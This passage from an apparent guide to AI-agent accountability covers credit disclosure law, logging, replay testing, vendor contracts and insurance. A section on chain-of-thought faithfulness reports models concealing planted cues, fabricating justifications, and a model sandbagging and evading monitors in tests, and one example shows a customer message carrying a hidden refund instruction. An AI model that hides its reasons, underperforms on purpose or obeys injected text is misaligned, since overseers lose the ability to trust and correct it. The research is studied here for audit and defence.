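| Federal US law | The retailer's address, the standard notice against discrimination, the credit agency's details, any score used, and her right to a free report | Within 30 days of a completed application |
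| Colorado | How to get the tool's name, version and developer, and how to correct her data | Within 30 days of the decision, from January 2027 |
| California, if its rules apply | The tool's purpose and output, and her privacy rights | Normally within 45 days of her request |

The retailer can send a Colorado customer a single notice under federal credit law if it also contains what the state requires.

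Each explanation depends on records. Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application and the information it used for 25 months after notifying her of its decision, and Colorado requires records to be kept for three years, so the model provider's 30-day logs won't be enough. Besides the version numbers its harness already stores for each case, the retailer should keep the applicant's data as they were that day, the credit policy in force at the time, the result, the reasons the system calculated, the letter, and the name of anyone who reviewed it. But the GDPR forbids keeping customers' data longer than necessary.

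### Banks, brokers and named managers

Many retailers leave the lending to a partner bank, which has to satisfy bank examiners. For 15 years, US banks' main guidance on models was a supervisory letter called SR 11-7, which vendors still mention. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators replaced it with the joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, but regulators can act against a bank whose poor handling of models is unsafe or breaks the law.

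A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a vendor tells the bank that its agent complies with the guidance, it is citing a text that doesn't cover agents. The guidance does cover a conventional statistical score that the agent looks up, but not the retailer's two fixed limits, because it also excludes simple rule-based software.

Sullivan & Cromwell point out, though, that general expectations about risk management still apply to banks' use of agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that regulators would soon ask banks for information about their use of such systems, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

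The guidance is still useful to a company with an agent. It recommends that the bank have experts critically examine each model, that those experts have enough independence and influence to force changes, and that the bank compare the model's predictions with what happened later. It recommends the same for models bought from vendors that keep their code secret. In the fridge example, this would mean checking a year later how many approved customers missed payments, and having somebody outside the sales team read the results.

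FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that decisions taken over many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms track what agents do, limit what they can reach, and decide where a person must step in. The report creates no new rules, and it concerns brokers, so it doesn't cover a fridge loan. But a broker whose agent places trades should expect examiners to ask about these points.

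Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against her personally if she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The regime has no separate role for AI, so if an agent refuses loans for bad reasons, the manager responsible for lending has to show what she asked before approving the agent, what evidence she saw, and what she did when complaints came in, even if a vendor built it.

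The retailer itself falls under this regime only if it needs authorisation for its lending. If it doesn't, it can still make one executive accountable for credit decisions. That role differs from the oversight that Article 26 of the AI Act requires. A clerk can watch the agent's decisions and stop it, but the executive answers for whether the clerk had the time, training and authority to do so. A committee is a poor substitute because, after a mistake, each member can claim to have relied on the others.

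### Does the law forbid models that nobody can fully interpret?

Nobody can yet fully trace how a large language model arrives at an answer. This seems to mean that a company can't explain the model's decisions and so can't lawfully let the model refuse credit.

The laws described above don't require that kind of understanding. The EU court asks for the procedure and principles applied to the person's data, not the algorithm. Colorado's reviewers need the main factors behind an output but not the model's weights. The US bank guidance accepts that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining the theory. A company can also use an uninterpretable model to read documents or write letters for a decision that the model doesn't make. In the fridge example, the language model can collect the application and send the letter while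 ordinary code applies the two limits. The company can then give the exact reasons for the decision without understanding how the language model works.

The argument is much stronger if the language model itself evaluates the application. Regulation B requires the retailer to give the true principal reasons for its decision. The retailer could ask the model for them, but the evidence on whether a model's stated reasons are true is discouraging and needs separate discussion.

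Alternatively, the retailer could test the decision from outside the model, by changing the customer's application and rerunning it. Suppose the model approves the original application 4 times out of 100. It approves it 90 times out of 100 with her debt payments lowered to $885, and 10 times with only the late payment removed. That is fairly good evidence that her debts were the main reason for the refusal. But if the model approves the unchanged application 45 times out of 100, her refusal was largely a matter of chance, and the retailer could not honestly write to her that her debts were the whole explanation.

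Such tests work best when an application consists of a few fields that the retailer can change one at a time. They work badly when the model has read a long conversation, because its decision could depend on a spelling mistake or a remark about the applicant's church. A decision based on that remark would also raise a discrimination problem, since US law forbids lenders to consider religion. If a lender lets a language model refuse credit based on free text and has no reliable way to find the model's main reasons, it probably can't comply with Regulation B, because it can't give true reasons for its refusals.

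A model that is easy to interpret isn't automatically lawful either. A rule that refused everyone from certain postcodes would be easy to explain but illegal in many places. If the retailer applied its two limits without human involvement, it would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22 and a way for European customers to contest the result.

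## What an agent's logs and stated reasons can prove

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $180 for a coffee machine she returned on day 60, although the retailer accepts returns for only 30 days. The customer claimed in her message that an employee called Anna had promised her 90 days. The payment system released the money because the amount was below the $200 limit. A manager now wants to know why the agent approved the refund.

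The manager can get a record of what happened from the log, including the message, the order lookup, the refund request and the payment. She might get a reconstruction by running the same case through the same agent, if it pays again. A causal explanation would identify what made the difference, for instance that the agent wouldn't have paid without the sentence about Anna, and neither the record nor the reconstruction does that. If she asks the agent, it may answer that it made an exception for a loyal customer, which is plausible but may have nothing to do with why it paid.

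### Testing whether stated reasons are true

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what actually produced the output. A faithful reason can still be a bad one. "I paid because she sounded angry" may accurately describe how an agent made a poor decision. A careful discussion of customer loyalty may be unfaithful, if loyalty had little to do with why the agent paid.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can't look up the true cause of an answer, so they plant a known one and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

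1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, say D. The cue might be a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to D.
4. Have a judge, usually another model, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.
5. Divide the number of acknowledged cases by the number of switches. The result is the faithfulness rate.

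Anthropic researchers ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six types of cue. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so a long, careful explanation is not evidence of honesty.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. The models switched to the planted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It varied greatly with the type of cue but didn't consistently rise with model size.

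| Cue | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert supposedly believes it | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grader supposedly expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone supposedly took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are for social pressure, and the claim about Anna is the same kind of pressure. The exact percentages are less informative. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's cues were blunter and the judge was more lenient. Judging the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. If a vendor advertises a faithfulness rate, the retailer should ask which cues and which judge were used.

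### Results on newer models

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also measured how often each model chose the planted answer without any cue, because Young's procedure doesn't separate these chance matches from real influence. All eleven chose the planted answer more often when given a simple cue. GPT-5.5 concealed the cue's influence most. Its rate of following the cue without mentioning it was 38 percentage points higher than chance would explain, compared with only three points for two open models.

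The researchers then hid the planted answer behind a calculation. The rate at which models followed the cue without disclosing it fell to near the baseline for most models, and to five points above it for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder cue often but almost always disclosed it. The rate probably fell because a model can copy a ready-made answer without writing anything down but has to do a long calculation in its written reasoning. The test can't rule out that some models failed to solve the harder cue.

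Dhoot and colleagues also followed one open model, OLMo 3, through its training. After the first stage of additional training, the model often found the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the planted one, and described how it gave in. After the next stage it gave in less often, but when it did, it tended to work out a justification for the planted answer and present it as its own insight. An investigator reading that text would see an argument with no obvious gaps.

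The refund agent gets much of its information from tools, which seems to make its reasoning even less likely to show what influenced a decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models hints about a user's preferences, such as her political views, placing the same text either in her message or in the result of a tool call. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor their answer when the hint came from a tool. A note in the retailer's order record that a customer complains a lot could influence her refund without appearing in the agent's reasoning.

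Instructing models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably narrow the gap between how openly they disclosed hints in user messages and hints in tool results. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about hints in the user's message.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor through its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests Astra deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting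 a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

These findings mean that a company can't assume newer models will be easier to read. They come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra hides its reasons when it handles refunds. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about its design, a looped transformer. They fear that other developers will copy and extend it until people can't read a model's reasoning at all.

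### Reasoning summaries

Many vendors show customers only a summary of an agent's reasoning. A summary can leave out a cue that appears in the full text, and the customer can't check for omissions without that text.

Young's study provides the closest evidence, although it compares the reasoning with the final answer rather than with a summary. A rough keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers, and the customer with the coffee machine would see only the answer. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

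The retailer's lawyer should ask whether the log contains the original reasoning or a summary, who holds the original and for how long, and whether the retailer could get it in a dispute.

### What imperfect reasoning is still good for

Some researchers think the planted-cue tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three fairly small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might remind the model of a real fact that leads it to the answer. The results from Dhoot and colleagues also support reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct, at least when the misconduct would take several steps of calculation or planning. The models usually wrote about a cue even when they could have worked it out silently. But nobody had told these models to hide anything, and training could change the habit.

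An agent's stated reasoning is most useful for finding things to check. If the agent wrote that the coffee machine arrived 28 days ago, the manager can compare this with the delivery record and may find the error in a minute. If the reasoning mentions Anna, the manager can search the other 20,000 cases that month for the same name.

The absence of a factor from the agent's reasoning proves much less. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the sentence about Anna caused the refund, then finds no mention of it in the reasoning. Assume the model mentions Anna only when the sentence did cause the refund. If such influences appear in its reasoning 70% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%. If they appear 25% of the time, it falls only to about 16%. The retailer therefore shouldn't use a chain of thought that doesn't mention a customer's religion to show a regulator that the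 agent ignored it, or copy reasons from a chain of thought into a letter refusing credit.

Reading an agent's reasoning may also add little to reading the rest of the case. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna look for answers tailored to a user's preferences. Given a tailored answer and an untailored one, it rated the tailored one as more likely to be tailored 71% to 73% of the time. Access to the reasoning added one to two percentage points when the hint about the user's preferences was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the hint came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points from the reasoning in every condition.

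### A sufficient record for one refund

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the people who own and approve them. OpenAI advises companies to log at least who started the task, the agent's identity, the relevant context and policy, each tool action and its destination, approvals, and the result. A sufficient record for the coffee machine would look like this.

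| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising person | The manager who approved version 12 of the refund policy; the customer whose login started the case | Whether anyone allowed refunds after 30 days |
| Agent identity | The refund agent, the running copy and the task token | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Model and configuration | Model name sent and returned, effort setting, and versions of the system prompt, tools and harness | Whether the retailer had tested this agent |
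| Inputs | Every text and image sent to the model, in order | Whether the agent saw the claim about Anna |
| Retrieved documents | The order record and policy passage as they were that day | Whether the agent had the right delivery date |
| Tool calls | Each request with its inputs, result and time, including failures and retries | Whether the agent first tried something else |
| Approvals and checks | Under $200: yes. Earlier refund: none. Human approval: not required | Whether a control failed or nobody had built one |
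| Result | $180 paid to the customer's card, the payment reference and the exact email | What the retailer paid and promised |
| Stated reason | The reasoning or summary, labelled as model output | What the model wrote at the time, as opposed to later |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on a field the log doesn't contain, no number of other entries can establish whether the agent complied. If the retailer requires approval for refunds above $200 but doesn't log approvals, its refund records can't show whether anyone approved those refunds. The log should also state when a step wasn't required, because an empty approval field could mean that the refund didn't need approval, that it needed approval but didn't get it, or that the software failed to record the approval.

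Retries are easy to overlook. In an example from the same paper, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a reworded version. If the log recorded only the final email, it would look like an ordinary message.

The record also has to be protected against later changes. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. At the second, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, the log is hash-chained, which means each entry includes a short code calculated from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them. In the researchers' own trial, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds,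 so the delay is a weak reason to skip these steps. A retailer that holds the signing key could still rewrite its own log and sign it again. It could guard against this by sending each day's final code to an outside party.

Full records contain a lot of personal data. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that by default logs only hashes of each prompt and response, which can later prove that a stored text is the one the model received or wrote. Nobody can recover the text from its hash, so the retailer could keep the texts in its case system, with restricted access and a deletion date, and put the hashes in the log.

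Buyers can't yet rely on a standard to settle these details. The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and a European logging standard is still in draft (Mahale, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, 2026). *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of existing systems, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of evidence. The retailer can run its own test by picking a refund at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct it from the log.

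### Why replay may give a different answer

With a complete record, the retailer can replay the case in two ways. It can feed the stored model outputs back into the rest of the software to check whether the payment system would release the $180 again. Ordinary code should give the same result each time. The retailer can also call the model again with the stored inputs, but this time the agent may refuse the refund.

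Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Even at temperature zero, small rounding differences remain, because the number of requests a provider processes together affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that such a difference can change which token ranks highest, which then leads to a different continuation. If "refund" and "refuse" are almost equally likely, the number of requests from other customers could affect which one the model chooses.

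Engineers can remove this effect. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from a small model in 1,000 runs, but the basic version of its method reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture of ordinary systems, citing research in which more than 98% of tokens matched when the sampling settings were fixed. In its own tests, agents that write code reproduced their output perfectly, while agents that write prose tended to paraphrase. A replay of the refund agent may therefore produce the same tool call with a differently worded email. But even when 98% of tokens match, a difference in one of the others could change the agent's decision.

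The provider may also have changed or retired the model since the refund, and the order record may have changed. The retailer should therefore replay a disputed case within days, using stored tool results and a simulated payment tool. It should run the case perhaps 100 times and report how often the agent pays. Getting the same answer would show only that the process is repeatable. The agent could pay because of Anna every time, and the manager still wouldn't know that was the reason.

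### Changing one fact and rerunning the case

The retailer can look for the cause without relying on the model's account of itself by changing one fact and rerunning the case, as with the refused credit application. Suppose the agent gives a refund in 70 of 100 runs with the original message, but in only 3 of 100 when a neutral sentence of similar length replaces the one about Anna. Apart from sampling error, at least about 96% of the refunds in the first group depended on that sentence ((70 − 3) / 70 ≈ 0.96). At the earlier estimate of 15 cents a run, the test costs $30.

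Asking another AI to read the log would be cheaper but much less reliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best AI judges identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found that AI auditors became much worse at finding the origin of an error when the report included another agent's conclusion, even though the evidence was the same. The retailer should therefore remove the refund agent's explanation before giving a case to an AI reviewer.

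Shah's method is to find the step where things went wrong. In one of his examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out the earlier decision.

1. Keep every step before the one under test exactly as it was.
2. Have the model make that step's choice again, let the agent continue from there, and repeat this many times with simulated tools.
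3. Measure how much the share of bad outcomes changes, with a confidence interval.
4. Do the same for each step. The last step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference is the point of commitment.

An irrelevant early step can appear important in this test because everything after it also runs again with fresh randomness. Mahale analyses an invented four-step chain in which redoing an irrelevant step has exactly the same effect as redoing the decisive one. Holding the later randomness fixed separates the two, but then the decisive step shows no effect in about one run in ten. Shah's rule and this alternative identified different steps in 52 of 60 trials. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became settled, while the alternative finds the step whose own choice contributed most. A company that reports "the cause" should state which of these it means.

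Causes can also work jointly. If the agent pays the refund only when the customer mentions Anna and the delivery date is missing, changing either fact prevents the refund, so each seems fully responsible. Shah handles this with Shapley values, which average each step's effect over all the orders in which the steps could be added. In a simulation with two joint causes, this method assigned them effects of 0.44 and 0.45, out of a total of 0.91.

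Both papers tested their methods only on constructed examples, without live tools. Changing a single sentence is simpler and probably good enough for most refund disputes, as long as someone suspects the right sentence. The agent's written reasoning can suggest which sentence to try, and a wrong suggestion costs only another $30.

### Fixed rules and interpretability tools

The retailer doesn't have to infer the reason if ordinary code makes the final decision, as with the fixed credit limits. For the coffee machine, the log would show that a rule compared day 60 with the 30-day limit and refused the refund. The model could still cause a mistake by giving the rule a delivery date from the customer's message, so the code should take the date from the carrier's record. Fixed rules suit deadlines and amounts much better than questions such as whether a crack in a photograph looks like transport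 damage.

Researchers use interpretability tools to try to explain a model's output from the calculations inside it. Some look for a circuit, a set of internal components that together produce a behaviour. In principle, this could reveal that a remark about Anna influenced a decision even if the model's reasoning never mentioned her. After its findings on Astra, OpenAI wrote that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

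Circuit analysis is currently weak evidence of why a model made a particular decision. Mahale cites his own companion study, in which he varied seven reasonable choices that an analyst has to make, and the claim about the model's circuit flipped in 73.2% of the pairs of analyses he compared. This is one researcher's result, but the other side in a lawsuit could use it to challenge such an analysis. Circuit analysis also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a retailer renting a closed model doesn't have. If a vendor offers circuit analysis to prove why its agent refused a customer, the retailer should ask whether a second analyst reached the same conclusion after making different but equally reasonable choices.

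## Who bears the loss: contracts, liability law and insurance

Even if reruns of the coffee machine case show that an update to the vendor's harness caused the wrong refund, the retailer may have to bear the loss.

A customer's claim against the retailer depends on consumer law, the law of negligence, or what the retailer promised her. The retailer's claim against the vendor that supplied its AI agent depends mainly on their contract. The customer never signed that contract, so a clause limiting the vendor's liability doesn't reduce what the retailer owes her, only what the retailer can recover from the vendor. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake whether or not it could recover the money from a supplier.

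*Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists harms an agent can do to outsiders, such as sending wrong orders to suppliers, rejecting job applicants unfairly and misusing personal data. Standard contracts rarely make the vendor cover the resulting claims, and the firm calls this a liability gap.

### What the standard terms promise

Four kinds of clause determine most of what a company can recover. A warranty is a promise about the product. An exclusion bars recovery for certain kinds of loss, and a cap limits the total amount. An indemnity is one party's promise to pay if a third party sues the other. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with OpenAI's 2025 services agreement.

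| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on accuracy; the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data, the cost of a substitute | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, and breaches of security or confidentiality terms |
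| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Changes | New terms take effect after 30 days; Anthropic may end the contract on 30 days' notice | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality; the customer then has five business days to decide to leave |

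OpenAI has since replaced its agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks the edition dated 1 January 2026, shows the same 12-month cap, exclusion of indirect losses and five-day window. ConductAtlas also quotes a 12-month cap from Cohere, another model provider.

The indemnities would help if someone claimed the agent's emails copied copyrighted text. They don't cover a wrong refund or a disclosed address. Even for copyright, Anthropic excludes claims to the extent they arise from combining its service with other companies' technology, which an agent vendor's harness always does. OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta services or for output when the customer ignored its safety features.

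The 2025 edition also requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims related to the customer's own applications, and the cap doesn't apply. If shoppers sued OpenAI over the refund agent, the agent vendor might have to pay, though its contract with the retailer may have a similar clause.

Newer terms mention agents directly. Since November 2026, OpenAI's service terms have made users of its agentic features responsible for what those features do, including any purchases. Users must also oversee the features suitably and report payment errors to their bank.

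### A $2 million loss under a $300,000 cap

The retailer pays its agent vendor $300,000 a year under terms like Anthropic's. It has the daily refund limit of $15,000 but never built the check that each order belongs to the customer who is writing. After a faulty harness update, the agent pays $6,000 a day in wrong refunds, which together with the usual $9,000 in refunds reach but don't exceed the limit. It also includes other customers' order histories in its replies, and nobody notices either problem for 30 days.

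| Loss | Amount | Likely treatment under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $180,000 | Direct loss |
| Compensation to customers whose data the agent disclosed | $620,000 | Disputed |
| Lawyers, investigators and notices to customers | $300,000 | Disputed |
| Temporary staff while the agent is off | $250,000 | Probably excluded as the cost of a substitute |
| Profit lost because customers leave | $650,000 | Excluded |

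The retailer's lawyer would work through the claim in this order.

1. **Find a broken promise.** If the vendor promised only an "as is" service, a bad decision by the agent may not breach anything. The lawyer would look for a security commitment, a description in the documentation that the update contradicted, or a negligence claim that the contract leaves open. Without one of these, the retailer recovers nothing.
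2. **Remove the excluded losses.** Lost profit and temporary staff come to $900,000, which leaves $1.1 million.
3. **Settle what counts as direct.** The vendor will argue that compensation and response costs are indirect. If it wins, only the $180,000 in refunds is left.
4. **Apply the cap.** If the vendor loses that argument, the cap still reduces $1.1 million to $300,000.

The retailer therefore recovers either nothing, $180,000 or $300,000, and bears at least 85% of the loss. The result could be worse for a new deployment, because the cap is based on fees already paid. If the retailer pays quarterly and the failure comes in the third month, the cap may be only $75,000. A better clause would set the cap at a fixed sum or a full year's fees, whichever is higher.

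The model provider would contribute even less. At the earlier estimate of 15 cents a case, the provider earns about $36,000 a year from the retailer's 20,000 monthly cases. If the model caused the failure and the vendor recovered all of those fees, that would cover less than 2% of the loss.

A cap is also only useful if the vendor can pay it. The same update could affect all the vendor's clients at once, and 40 clients with caps of $300,000 each could together claim up to $12 million. The retailer should ask to see the vendor's accounts and proof of its insurance.

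Vendors have a reasonable case for caps. If a $2 million loss had a 2% chance of occurring each year, covering it would cost an average of about $40,000 a year, or 13% of the fee. But the vendor doesn't know the probability, which depends partly on controls that only the retailer can build. In this case, a check in the retailer's database would have prevented the disclosures. If vendors paid for every loss, their clients would have little reason to build such checks.

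The argument is weaker for mistakes that only the vendor can prevent, such as releasing an update without testing it. For those, the retailer could seek a separate, higher cap on data incidents, often called a super-cap, and have the contract list compensation, investigation and customer notices as direct losses. With a $1.5 million super-cap, it could recover $920,000 for the disclosures as well as the $180,000 in refunds, leaving it to bear $900,000 instead of $1.7 million.

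### Liability that a contract can't remove

Clifford Chance notes that certain jurisdictions don't let a supplier exclude by contract its liability for death or injury caused by negligence, or exclude some duties under data protection, employment and consumer law. Newer rules address software and AI more directly.

The California law mentioned earlier, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, could apply to the model provider, the agent vendor and the retailer all at once. It removes one defence but creates no new grounds to sue. A customer who sues because her address was disclosed still has to show, for example, that somebody's carelessness harmed her.

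The defendants can still blame each other. Baker McKenzie notes that the statute lets them present evidence of comparative fault, which is each party's share of responsibility. A court might decide that the vendor was 70% at fault for the update and the retailer 30% for the missing check. In California, a person can usually collect all of her economic loss from any one of the defendants at fault, so the customer could take the full sum from the retailer. The retailer would then have to pursue the vendor's 70% share, and their contract might limit that claim. Baker McKenzie advises companies to document who is responsible for what, which would help in the dispute between the retailer and the vendor.

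The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. A defect can come from a later update under the manufacturer's control, or from a missing security update. A contract can't exclude this liability to the injured person.

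The directive is of limited use in the refund agent case. Only individuals can claim, so the retailer couldn't use it to recover its $2 million. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data files. They can't claim for purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination alone. A customer who was wrongly refused $48, or whose address the agent disclosed, has to rely on other law.

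It would matter more if the retailer let the agent reset customers' internet-connected kettles and a faulty reset started a kitchen fire. The customer would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is likely to be right but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The logs described earlier could therefore help the manufacturer as much as the customer.

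### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

An outsider may also be able to sue the vendor directly. *Mobley v. Workday*, the discrimination case mentioned earlier, is the main US test of this. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours.

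Judge Rita Lin first had to decide whether Workday, a software company, could be liable under laws written for employers. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing applicants.

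In June 2026 she went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the state's anti-discrimination law regulates. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* adds that she allowed a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history, to proceed.

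The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in September 2026 applicants asked the judge to certify wider classes covering age, sex, disability and race. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to dissolve the age group. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, says she will hear arguments on class certification in March.

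Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says each customer switches on and configures the features separately, and that nobody has shown that its tools scored most of the applications. It also denies discriminating and says it tests its products for bias. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

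The argument about configuration could defeat the group claims without settling whether Workday was an agent. According to Infobae, Workday proposes that people who lose their place in the group bringing age claims could still bring individual cases. The cost would probably deter most of them, so the ruling on certification greatly affects how much a vendor stands to lose.

A company that uses such tools can still be liable for its own hiring decisions, even if the vendor can be sued too. The theory depends on laws that regulate employers and their agents, so it doesn't automatically make the refund agent's vendor liable to a customer with a broken kettle. But vendors that expect to be sued will have more reason to ask their clients for indemnities. The retailer's lawyer should refuse any indemnity that covers the vendor's own mistakes.

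### Insurance exclusions and new policies

The retailer's existing insurance policies might also not cover the $2 million loss. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and some harms from advertising, so it probably wouldn't pay for wrong refunds. A crime policy covers theft, but nobody stole the money. Cyber insurance often covers the cost of a data leak, but some policies only apply if an outsider broke in, and here the retailer's own agent sent the data.

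A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover a loss that an agent causes. Insurers call this silent cover, and some have begun to remove it. Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harms that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, for almost any use of AI by anyone, in directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies. These exclusions apply only if the insurer adds them to the policy, so the retailer should check for them at every renewal.

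Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began selling a policy for claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. One example was a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

A policy of this kind covers a decline in the agent's performance, so it wouldn't necessarily pay for the mistakes of an agent that works as well as it did in its tests. The insurer needs a starting figure to measure the decline against, which gives the retailer another reason to keep its test results. Before buying, the retailer should ask which test measures the decline, whether cover continues after a model change, and whether the policy pays for the retailer's own losses as well as other people's claims.

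A policy with a $1 million limit and a $100,000 deductible that covered the compensation and response costs would pay $820,000 of that $920,000. The insurer could then usually pursue the vendor in the retailer's place, but it would have only the retailer's rights, so the $300,000 cap would still apply. The retailer should show the insurer its vendor contract when applying for the policy, because an insurer that learns of the cap only after a loss may dispute the claim.

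### Clauses to negotiate

Contract clauses can also reduce the size of a loss or make it easier to prove who caused it. Vendors have an understandable objection to each of the clauses buyers most often want.

| What the retailer wants | The vendor's objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of any change to the model, prompt or harness | The model provider may not tell the vendor, and urgent fixes can't wait | Advance notice of planned changes, and notice of urgent ones within a day |
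| Time to test a change, and a right to delay it | Running old versions for single clients is expensive and leaves known flaws open | Delay for planned changes until the old model shuts down, but not for security fixes |
| Full logs of every disputed case | Logs may reveal trade secrets or other clients' data | Export of the retailer's own cases, with secret parts shown only to an independent expert |
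| Notice of incidents within 24 hours | Early reports are often wrong, and a client could use them as admissions | A short first notice that admits nothing, then a full report |
| A right to stop the agent at once without paying | A client could use this to avoid fees in a quiet month | Stopping is always allowed, but fees stop only if the vendor is at fault |
| A right to leave without penalty if the agent gets worse | The discount assumed a full term, and "worse" is vague | Exit with a refund if results on an agreed test fall below an agreed level |

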